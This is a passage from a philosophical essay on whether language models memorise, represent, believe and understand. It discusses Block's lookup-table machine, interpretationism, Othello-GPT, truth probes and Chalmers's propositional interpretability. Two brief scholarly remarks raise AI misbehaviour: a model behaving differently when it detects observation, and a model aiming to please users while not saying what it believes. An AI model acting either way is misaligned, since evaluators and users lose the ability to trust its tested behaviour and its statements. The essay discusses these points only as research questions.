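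To use the same reasoning on a network, we need to know how much it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. The researchers measured how many fewer bits they would need to encode the strings if they used the model's predictions. As they added strings, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a network's parameters are mostly its weights). Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

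The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the task and the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for transformers that memorised random labels, and *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 for factual knowledge.

Othello-GPT has 25.3 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could memorise about 91 million bits, or 11 megabytes. A complete table would pair every possible sequence of moves with the legal next moves, which takes at least as many entries as there are complete games. Yong and Yong (2019), in *An estimation method for game complexity*, estimated the number of games by choosing moves at random. If there are *c*₁ options for the first move, *c*₂ for the second and so on, the probability of a particular game is one divided by

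*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*_N.

The average of this product over many random games therefore approaches the total number of games. For noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 games, ten estimates ranged from 248,988 to 260,562. For Othello, the estimate was 6.47 × 10⁵⁴. Even at one bit per game, the table would be about 7 × 10⁴⁶ times too large for the network.

The network could not even have memorised all its training games. Specifying one game out of 6.47 × 10⁵⁴ takes about 182 bits, so 20 million games take about 3.6 billion bits, or 40 times the network's estimated capacity. Even if the network used all of the 32 bits in which software usually stores a parameter, it could hold only 810 million bits. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their network predicted almost no illegal moves after training without a quarter of the game tree.

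Llama-3-8B learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one 2,000th of that text, though this estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that is not in their training data.

A model that reproduces a passage from its training text may not have stored that passage. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could complete it word for word. With enough training text, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen.

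A limit on size rules out a complete table, but not a small table combined with some tricks. Block anticipated such a hybrid, with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else they associated with their father. Block thinks such tricks could save memory without making the machine any smarter. A bag of heuristics might be a hybrid of this kind, so the size argument alone does not show that Othello-GPT does anything better than that.

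### Where does the verdict stop applying?

Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but he does not say exactly what the machine would need. The table compares his machine with four harder cases on properties that might separate computing an answer from looking it up.

| Case | Much smaller than a full table | Handles inputs it has not stored | Reuses parts | Intermediate states that mean something |
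|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | No | No | Only the openings of conversations | No |
| Memorised training sums | No | No | No sign of it | No sign of them |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 | Yes | Probably | Yes | A rough size and a last digit |
| Stored facts | Not if the facts are unrelated | New wordings and some combinations | Yes | A description of the subject |
| Othello-GPT's pattern neurons | Yes | Yes | Little across squares | The board |

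Handling new inputs is the easiest property to test. The modular addition network failed on new sums while it relied on memorised ones. If its training had included all 12,769 sums, it could have become a Blockhead for addition, with perfect answers and no method. The size argument would not have helped, because the full table takes only

12,769 × log₂ 113 ≈ 87,000 bits,

which about 24,000 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each. Block's reasoning would then count against the claim that the network adds, but not against the claim that it gives the right sums.

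Compression, which Dennett and Shieber require, is a poor test of factual knowledge, because a system has to store any facts it cannot calculate. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

Block also doubted that compression was enough for intelligence. He imagined a robot that works out what a person would say from a description of that person's psychological mechanisms. The robot needs no giant table, but he thought it might only simulate thinking. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this claim went too far.

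Even Block's machine can reuse some of its parts. If it stores the conversations as a branching tree, all conversations with the same opening share one copy of that opening. Block says this makes the machine no more intelligent, which seems right, because the shared opening is useful only in conversations that begin that way. The feature for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is useful in more varied contexts, from sums to journal citations, and when the model adds 36 and 59, looking up 6 + 9 is only one step of the calculation.

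The pattern neurons are a harder case, because each one typically detects patterns for a single square. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time on the 48 squares outside the central area. The probability of a move to the square fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The effects were less specific for the squares around the starting discs, which suggests those squares share more of their mechanism.

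The pattern neurons differ most clearly from Blockhead in that they respond to the network's internal board. A point in Block's tree records only the exact conversation so far, so equivalent conversations lead to different points. By contrast, different orders of moves can produce the same Othello position, and the network can then treat them alike. Grouping games by position makes the task much smaller. *Othello is Solved* (2023) cites an estimate of 10²⁸ positions, far fewer than the number of games, and 1,036 patterns are enough to determine the legal moves in every position. Once a network has computed the board, a list of patterns is a reasonable way to apply the rule.

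Block's verdict depends on the machine matching whole inputs to whole stored answers. It does not apply when a system's answers depend on internal states that group inputs by what matters for the task, even if the system also uses lookup. The verdict therefore covers only one of the four harder cases, the memorised sums. The boundary is not sharp, because a network can compute some answers and retrieve others.

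A system that is not a Blockhead may still not be intelligent. ELIZA is not a complete table of answers, and Block thinks it has no intelligence either. Othello-GPT's local rules differ from ELIZA's tricks because they update a representation of the board, and later rules can correct that representation. ELIZA could store a sentence about someone's father and repeat it later, but it had no representation of the father that a further remark could correct.

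## Can a mechanism defeat an attribution if minds are read off behaviour?

Block's machine converses sensibly for an hour, and Block still denies that it thinks. His verdict depends on the idea that two systems could behave alike while only one of them had a mind. Interpretationists reject this idea, at least for beliefs and desires. In their view, a system is a believer if its behaviour is best understood as a believer's, whatever is inside it. Even a strict interpretationist has reasons to look inside, although this view seems to make internal evidence irrelevant.

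### What an interpretation has to explain

Dennett defended interpretationism in the essay "True Believers", and Davidson defended another version. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If someone walks into a café and asks for a coffee, the best explanation is usually that they want one and believe the café sells it. Davidson also thought that nothing can have some beliefs without having many others. His reason, according to Cappelen and Dever (2025) in *Going Whole Hog*, was that error is possible only against a background of widespread success.

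Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, count such an explanation as good enough if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than explaining the fall by gravity, and it predicts less well what apples do in other circumstances. Cell biology could in principle explain why a customer buys a coffee, but that explanation would be far more complicated than saying that the customer wants one, and not much more accurate. By this standard, the customer has a desire and the apple does not.

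In the strongest version of the view, one successful test settles very little, because the attribution has to fit everything the system does and would do, even in situations that never arise. Dennett and Davidson thus stand between Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs correspond directly to physical things in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who thought there are no beliefs. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* takes this range of positions from Dennett's paper "Real Patterns".

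### Evidential and constitutive defeat

A mechanism could defeat the attribution of a mental state evidentially or constitutively. Defeat is evidential if learning about the mechanism changes what we should expect the system to do, and so weakens the behavioural case for the attribution. It is constitutive if the mechanism lacks something that having the mental state consists in, so that the attribution would be false however the system behaved. Interpretationists can accept only evidential defeat, because they think having a belief consists in having the right pattern of behaviour.

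Some simple probability makes the difference clear. Let *A* be the claim that the attribution is true, *D* a complete pattern of actual and possible behaviour, and *M* a description of the mechanism. For an interpretationist, *M* adds nothing once we know *D*:

P(*A* | *D*, *M*) = P(*A* | *D*).

But nobody ever observes a complete pattern. The probability of *A* given the mechanism is therefore a sum over all the patterns the system might have:

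P(*A* | *M*) = Σ P(*A* | *D*) × P(*D* | *M*).

Learning *M* can change this sum only by making some patterns more likely and others less likely, but in practice the change can be large.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. The horse classifier's high test score was consistent with it responding to horses or often responding to photographers' tags, and the heatmaps made the second much more likely. For an interpretationist, failures such as calling a tagged Ferrari a "horse" count directly against the claim that the classifier can recognise horses, while the heatmaps count only because they indicated that such failures were likely. If the classifier had got every possible picture right, the heatmaps would have been no reason to deny it the ability.

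The Clock and Pizza networks are the opposite case. They add two numbers modulo 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and the networks get all of them right. Anyone who checks every sum knows the complete pattern of answers. Learning that one network finds midpoints on a circle gives no reason to expect failures, so an interpretationist cannot count it against the claim that the network adds. A drawback of this view is that a table of 3,481 stored answers would pass the same test.

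Looking inside can also reveal a simpler explanation of behaviour already observed. ELIZA's keyword rules are short, and they predict its replies better than any theory of what it believes about a user's father. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, ELIZA therefore never had beliefs. The keyword rules were the better explanation even before anyone read the program, and reading it only made them easy to find.

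But a description of the mechanism is not always a simpler explanation. Cappelen and Dever criticise the argument that a language model is "just" autocomplete because it predicts text. A model that predicts text may also do other things, just as a hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton but is also money. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the similar mistake of inferring from a model's training to predict tokens that it does nothing else. We could predict a model's answers from a list of its billions of multiplications, but the list would be no simpler than a cell-by-cell account of someone buying coffee.

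### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever start from the ordinary observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. In their view, answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, intentions come with goals, and anything that chooses actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Grzankowski and colleagues single this out as an unusually broad defence of AI mentality, though it takes no position on consciousness.

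Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as strong evidence of mental states but not as what those states consist in, so they are not interpretationists. They call theirs "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They therefore have to allow for constitutive defeat, in which a sceptic identifies something that every mind needs and shows that language models lack it. They think nobody has done this.

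Their first step relies on people's accuracy at detecting minds, which they put at well over 99%. Hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. They add that ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one case, a vice-president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four sentences.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. People might have been good at recognising other people rather than minds in general. Cappelen and Dever reply that we also attribute mental states to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. That shows that we attribute minds widely, but not that we would be right about a system trained to continue human text, which would give many of the usual signs of a mind whether or not it had one.

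Cappelen and Dever also argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain has a part that contains the rules of grammar but rarely produces sentences. The speaker usually relies on remembered sentences and shortcuts, which the grammar part occasionally corrects. Someone who recorded the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think the speaker still follows the rules, because the rules determine which sentences are correct and have shaped the shortcuts. A linguist or a whole community could make the corrections instead of the grammar part.

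Llama-3-8B's arithmetic resembles this example, because training penalised wrong predictions and so shaped the model's heuristics to fit correct sums. If the argument works, finding only heuristics is no reason to deny that the model follows the rules of addition. We still need to know how well the heuristics match those rules on longer numbers, and the mechanism is evidence about that even if it does not settle what rule-following is.

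They argue against sufficiency by describing researchers who find the image that most strongly activates a neuron, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network detects snouts. The label comes from the researchers, so the image alone does not show that the neuron represents snouts. This is a fair criticism of relying on images, but it has less force against interventions. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside Othello-GPT, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, as the labels implied they would.

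Cappelen and Dever accept that a low-level explanation can sometimes defeat an attribution. The horse Clever Hans responded to a narrow range of cues and could not show, for example, that the order of two numbers makes no difference to their sum. They contrast him with an imagined Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by making marks on a blackboard and watching how colleagues react. Because this method is flexible enough to produce lemmas and use them in new proofs, they regard it as a way of doing mathematics. The horse and the mathematician differ in how much they can do, and an interpretationist would look at the same difference.

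### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to names that language models invent. They first develop the opposing view, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the page's author was referring to him. They argue that even a new sentence from a language model could get its meaning from human writing, because the model takes its words from human text and has picked up what makes that text intelligible.

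A name invented by the model is harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", a member of the Committee of Public Safety who was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably no human text had used it for him.

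The reference might still depend on the intentions of the people who built the model, trained it, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion. For example, they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion.

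The argument assumes that models can do such tasks reliably, which Lederman and Mahowald say needs more testing. It also requires some confidence in interpretationism, but not certainty. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.4. The new names raise the probability that the model has intentions from 0.2 to 0.7 if interpretationism is true, and leave it at 0.1 otherwise. If confidence in interpretationism itself stays the same, the overall probability rises from

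0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

These numbers are invented, but they show how evidence from behaviour can matter to someone who doubts that behaviour is all there is to having a mind.

Internal evidence could help test the explanation. If the model's features for Robespierre were active whenever it wrote about Marion Starlight, we could expect its later answers to fit Robespierre. If it had linked the name only to general phrases about the Revolution, its answers might fit different revolutionaries at different times. For an interpretationist, the features would matter because they help us predict those answers.

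### Varying the setting

Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but their claim is about method, and they leave open whether language models have mental states. They think internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs, desires and intentions by themselves, and researchers should start from behaviour in many settings.

They draw on an example from neuroscience. When weakly electric fish meet, they change their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another's ability to locate objects. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Watching fish catch prey led them to realise that such broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

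For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. They also call for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability. The original test of the horse classifier was not severe, because the classifier could get many of the pictures right by recognising tags. Varied and severe tests suit interpretationism because they sample more of the pattern of behaviour that an attribution has to fit.

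But researchers have to know what to vary, and internal methods can suggest it, as the heatmaps did with the photographers' tags. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results. They also acknowledge that behavioural tests have a weakness, because a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is observing it.

### Answers that change with the wording

If a small change in a question produces a very different answer, there may be no single set of beliefs and desires that best explains what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

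Not every change of answer is a problem. In an experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, models stated an opinion on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the question, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. People also change their minds after a debate. The objection is strongest when the change in wording gives the model no reason to answer differently.

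Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This fits changes of task, but it is less convincing when two conversations differ only in the wording of a factual question. It also narrows the attribution from "ChatGPT believes this" to "the agent in this conversation believes this".

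Their second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. This would explain answers that follow the user's opinions, but not answers that change at random. Internal evidence might show whether the model still represents its original answer as true when it gives a different one. The results so far are mixed. Ying and colleagues' truth probes barely beat guessing on such cases unless they had been trained on similar ones.

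Friedman and Duede also mention the possibility that a single believer has different beliefs in different contexts. Some philosophers already describe people this way. The interpretation would then have to include rules for when each belief is active, and with enough rules it would no longer be simpler than rival interpretations.

Software agents built on language models behave more stably. They divide a programming task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and an interpretationist can naturally explain this behaviour by beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open, partly because users set these agents' goals and many agents start each session without memories of earlier ones.

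### Minds that are only tables

Block's machine is a more direct objection, because it seems to have the right behaviour without a mind. Dennett's reply, about the explosion in the resources such a machine would need, depends on what happens inside the machine, so a strict interpretationist cannot use it. They can say instead that the machine's pattern of behaviour is incomplete because it produces no replies after an hour, but Block can always imagine a machine with a longer table.

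The remaining option is to accept that a large enough lookup table would have beliefs. Some philosophers give internal structure very little weight. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an input-output architecture comparable to the human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

Cappelen and Dever have an easier reply. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, he might be innocent, but it is still reasonable to think he is the murderer. Likewise, the possibility of a mindless machine that talks does not cancel the evidence we get from talking to a language model. This reply works for anyone who treats behaviour as evidence, but it does not help an interpretationist, whose claim about what beliefs are would be false if even one such machine were possible.

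The reply would also fail for a machine if someone found the table inside it. No existing language model could contain a complete table, so Block's machine is a bigger problem for interpretationism as a theory than for the attributions interpretationists make to these models.

### Which behaviour counts?

Interpretationists cannot count every failure against an attribution. If someone misjudges the height of a tree in heavy fog, we do not conclude that they cannot see. Cappelen and Dever also discuss the hollow mask illusion, in which people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards. Human vision works roughly as if objects were convex, which is usually right, so Cappelen and Dever blame the unusual object rather than the person's eyesight. They suggest that, because of its design and training, a language model's normal conditions may differ from ours. Its failure on a task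 that we find easy might then resemble an optical illusion.

This raises a problem for interpretationists. We seem to need facts about how the system works, or how it came to work that way, to decide which failures to discount. For example, the accurate map inside the random-walk taxi network is a reason to treat its illegal turns as lapses. If internal facts determine which behaviour counts, they seem to help determine what the network knows, as well as helping us predict its behaviour.

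An interpretationist can reply that internal facts only help us find the right interpretation, and that its success in predicting behaviour is what justifies it. Long before people understood the eye, they could discount a person's mistakes in fog because that person saw well again once the fog lifted. Similarly, someone could notice from the taxi network's routes alone that most of its errors come late in long rides. "It knows the map but can lose its place" would then predict its routes better than "it has no map".

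This reply does not help when two systems give the same answer to every input, as a Clock network and a table of all 3,481 sums would. The two might still behave differently if someone damaged them or trained them on a related task. An interpretationist who counts such differences could deny that the table adds, but one who counts only the answers must say it does. Ordinary practice does not clearly show whether to count them. We don't judge what people believe by what they would say after brain surgery, but we do judge whether they understand arithmetic partly by how easily they learn the next topic. Interpretationists therefore need a reason to count some of these possible behaviours and not others, and they cannot get it from the answers to the sums.

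## What would a realist require inside, and do the cases supply it?

A representational realist can use the network's intermediate states to explain why a Clock network adds and a table of the same sums does not. In the network, points on a circle stand for the two numbers, and the output depends on where those points are. The table has no intermediate states that could stand for anything. But the realist then has to explain what makes an internal state stand for something.

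### Information, use and function

Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the conditions set by the main philosophical theories of representation. The most important are that a state carries information about something, that the system uses this information, and that the state has the function of carrying it.

On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* only if, under suitable background conditions,

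P(*p* | *s*) = 1.

Other philosophers require only that *s* makes *p* more likely. The strict definition, on which *s* must guarantee *p*, excludes most of what probes find, such as an Othello board they can read with 99% accuracy. It also rules out misrepresentation, because *s* could never occur when *p* is false. The weaker definition is too easy to meet. A high move count in an Othello game makes it more likely that a corner is occupied, but a state that counts moves does not represent the corner.

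A state can be wrong if it has a function. According to teleosemantic theories, a state has the function of representing something if selection kept it because it carried information about that thing. If a state has the function of indicating a black disc on D5, it is wrong whenever it is active and the disc is white. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that training changes weights in a direction that lowers the error while mutations in evolution are random, since both processes set a standard for working normally.

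A state's function does not always settle what it represents. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects and helps them catch flies. Karen Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has seen correctly. If the state instead represents flies, the toad has made a mistake. The horse classifier raises the same problem. Training made it sensitive to photographers' tags because the tags were correlated with the label "horse". When it called a tagged Ferrari a horse, its internal state either correctly represented a tag or misrepresented the car as a horse. Either way, the classifier does not reliably recognise horses, so we can judge its ability without settling what the state represents.

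### Testing for error

A wrong output can come from a false representation or from a mistake later in the computation. Millière and Buckner's test for grammatical number checks whether the internal state was wrong and whether correcting it also corrects the output. The same test works for any representation that researchers can read and change.

The taxi network trained on random walks does fairly well on this test. Strengthening its signal for the true location prevented the illegal turn in about two thirds of the rides that had one, so it is reasonable to say that the network often misrepresents where it is.

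The chess network that Balogh and Jelasity tricked into illegal moves does much worse. Few of those moves would have been legal even on the board that the probes decoded from the network, so a false board cannot fully explain most of them. This assumes that the probes, which read only the last layer, found the board the network uses.

### From representation to belief

A representation is not enough for a belief. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for judging whether an internal state encodes what a language model believes.

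| Standard | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about things the model could be expected to know |
| Coherence | Treat related claims consistently, such as a claim and its negation |
| Uniformity | Encode truth in the same way across different topics |
| Use | Affect what the model goes on to do |

Truth probes have found states that are accurate on simple sentences, but the results on the other three standards are mixed. The standards also assume that a believer has some general marker of truth, which a realist could dispute. Othello-GPT, for example, doesn't need to mark sentences as true, because its state for "D5 is mine" can already be right or wrong, and the network uses that state to predict moves.

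Grace Helton's work suggests another requirement, that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. She argues that believers ought to revise a belief when they meet strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, so the facts stored in them seem to fail this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from its prompt, which changes its activations. On this view, the activations could count as beliefs even if the stored facts could not. The reversal experiments fit this distinction, since GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt but not one it had learned in training.

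Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. For a realist such as Jerry Fodor, a belief must also combine with desires to guide behaviour, and a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for realists than for interpretationists, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Researchers can record every activation, but the disputes over truth probes show that this is far from knowing what the activations represent.

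### Attitudes without minds

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests looking for generalized propositional attitudes, which play similar roles but need not be mental. This would allow progress without first deciding whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat, for instance, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Representations that are not like sentences, such as maps, also count if they can be accurate or inaccurate.

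Under this proposal, researchers would need to do more than find concepts inside a system. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers could identify the whole proposition, they would need to know whether the system has it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He notes that current methods for finding features don't clearly show how concepts combine into propositions, or which attitude the system takes to those propositions.

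Some of the smaller networks already fit this kind of description. The Sokoban agent has internal states that represent the directions in which it will push boxes, and changing these states changes its route. They resemble intentions because they represent what the agent will do and help cause it. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board resembles a belief because it tracks the moves the network has received. No one has found anything comparable to a desire to win in Othello-GPT, and nothing in its training on random games favoured developing one.

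The drawback is that if even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, finding them in a language model does not show that the model believes anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers accepts that whether it does is a separate question, and thinks that question is partly verbal because "belief" can mean several things. Generalized attitudes may still be enough for predicting what a system will do.

### Three tiers of understanding

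Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them and tracks changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule.

Their example of the conceptual tier is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. When Anthropic researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature carries information about the bridge and can affect the output, but such an extreme setting is weak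 evidence of how the model normally uses it.

Othello-GPT is their main case of tracking a changing world. They consider a sceptic who compares its board to a jet stream in a climate model, which someone with the right knowledge could find in the output even though the program may have no variable for it. In reply, they point out that simple linear probes can read the board and that changing it changes the network's moves. They also plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares were close together, as on a real board. This layout is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had found traces of one even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

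They also see signs of a broader grasp of the board in the copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Its predictions depended on squares far from the move, whereas the copy trained on random games relied mostly on the squares that made the move legal. Strong players consider the whole board too, but the championship copy represented the board much less accurately and made far more illegal moves, so its wider sensitivity may reflect confusion as well as understanding.

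The example of principled understanding is the network that learned to add modulo 113, which replaced memorised answers with a method that works for every pair of numbers. The tiers describe particular mechanisms rather than whole models, so one language model can have a general circuit for one task and rely on shallow associations for another.

### Rules tied to particular contents

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of steps from one representation to another, which helps to describe bags of heuristics. Content-specific steps work only for the things represented, as in going from "it is a dog" to "it has four legs". Other steps are general, such as inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A", which works whatever A and B are.

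Beckmann and Queloz mention Shea's work in discussing induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. One head has marked "Jordan" as the word that follows "Michael", and the other finds this mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. The procedure works equally well for random tokens. They do not call it principled understanding, their highest tier, because it does not connect facts. A general procedure is therefore not enough to reach that tier.

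Researchers can test for this distinction by asking whether the same mechanism would still work if the contents changed. Othello-GPT's rule about A4 fails this test because it applies only to A4 and its neighbours. Most of Othello-GPT's pattern neurons are also specific to particular squares. The neurons in Llama-3-8B that favour answers ending in 8 are similarly specific, though each covers many sums. The Clock's formula applies to all 113 numbers but only to addition. Generality is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the range of contents that an attribution covers.

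A system can fail this test and still have representations. The step from "dog" to "four legs" is content-specific, but someone who takes it is still thinking about dogs. Othello-GPT's local rules likewise operate on a representation of the board.

### Understanding in fragments

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* sets a standard that local rules can meet to some degree. By this standard, a system understands a property if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the world, and the system can use the model to make predictions. The last condition excludes information that only a researcher's probe can extract. Othello-GPT qualifies because its own predictions depend on the board.

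The paper offers two ways to tell a model from memorised data. One is compression. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L* is the length of the shortest description in bits. The rule for finding a remainder modulo 113 is far shorter than the 87,000-bit list of sums. But the comparison has to use a description of what the network computes, not a file of its weights. The paper's own network for this task has more than 260,000 weights in its MLP layers alone, so the file would be much longer than the list.

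The other test is robustness, meaning that predictions should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Vafa and colleagues' compression test checked this with different move orders that lead to the same Othello position. The network trained on random games nearly always passed and the one trained on championship games almost never did, so the favourable verdict on Othello-GPT is much better supported for the first network.

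According to the paper's "fractured understanding hypothesis", deep learning systems often understand real patterns but store them as a patchwork. Each part of a patchwork depends mostly on its own evidence, whereas in a unified theory evidence for one part supports the others, as observations of falling objects and of planets both support Newton's laws. The paper treats arithmetic in language models as such a partial understanding, because the models' heuristics capture real regularities that do not extend to all numbers.

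### Would people pass?

If messy, redundant mechanisms rule out understanding in networks, they may rule it out in people too. The paper on fractured understanding notes that a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that chess grandmasters rely heavily on pattern recognition. People also add using a mixture of memory and shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reply to critics who dismiss language models as pattern matchers that human thought involves a great deal of pattern recognition. Anyone who accepts that people understand these things has to give up the claim that messy, redundant mechanisms rule out understanding.

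This parity objection removes one reason to deny that networks understand, but it does not show that they do. It also compares network mechanisms that researchers have examined in detail with human mechanisms they know mostly through behaviour. The brain may contain heuristics like those in Llama-3-8B but combine them in ways the model does not.

A realist can reply that redundant copies and unfamiliar formats don't matter, because a state can carry information, guide behaviour and be wrong in any format. The differences that matter are those that would also lead us to deny that a person had the ability. Someone who sorted photographs by their tags would not be recognising horses, and someone who had only memorised a list of sums would not know how to add. But we would still say that someone could add if they first estimated the size of the answer and then worked out its last digit.

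How well the parts work together also matters. If someone came to believe that the Space Needle had moved to Paris, we would expect them to stop naming it as Seattle's landmark. Editing the fact in GPT-2 XL changed many of the model's statements about the Space Needle, but the model still named it as Seattle's landmark. People also sometimes fail to connect their beliefs, and Chalmers mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's term "in-between believing" for cases in which a person has no definite belief. That term describes the edited model better than saying it fully believes something about where the Space Needle is or has memorised a sentence.
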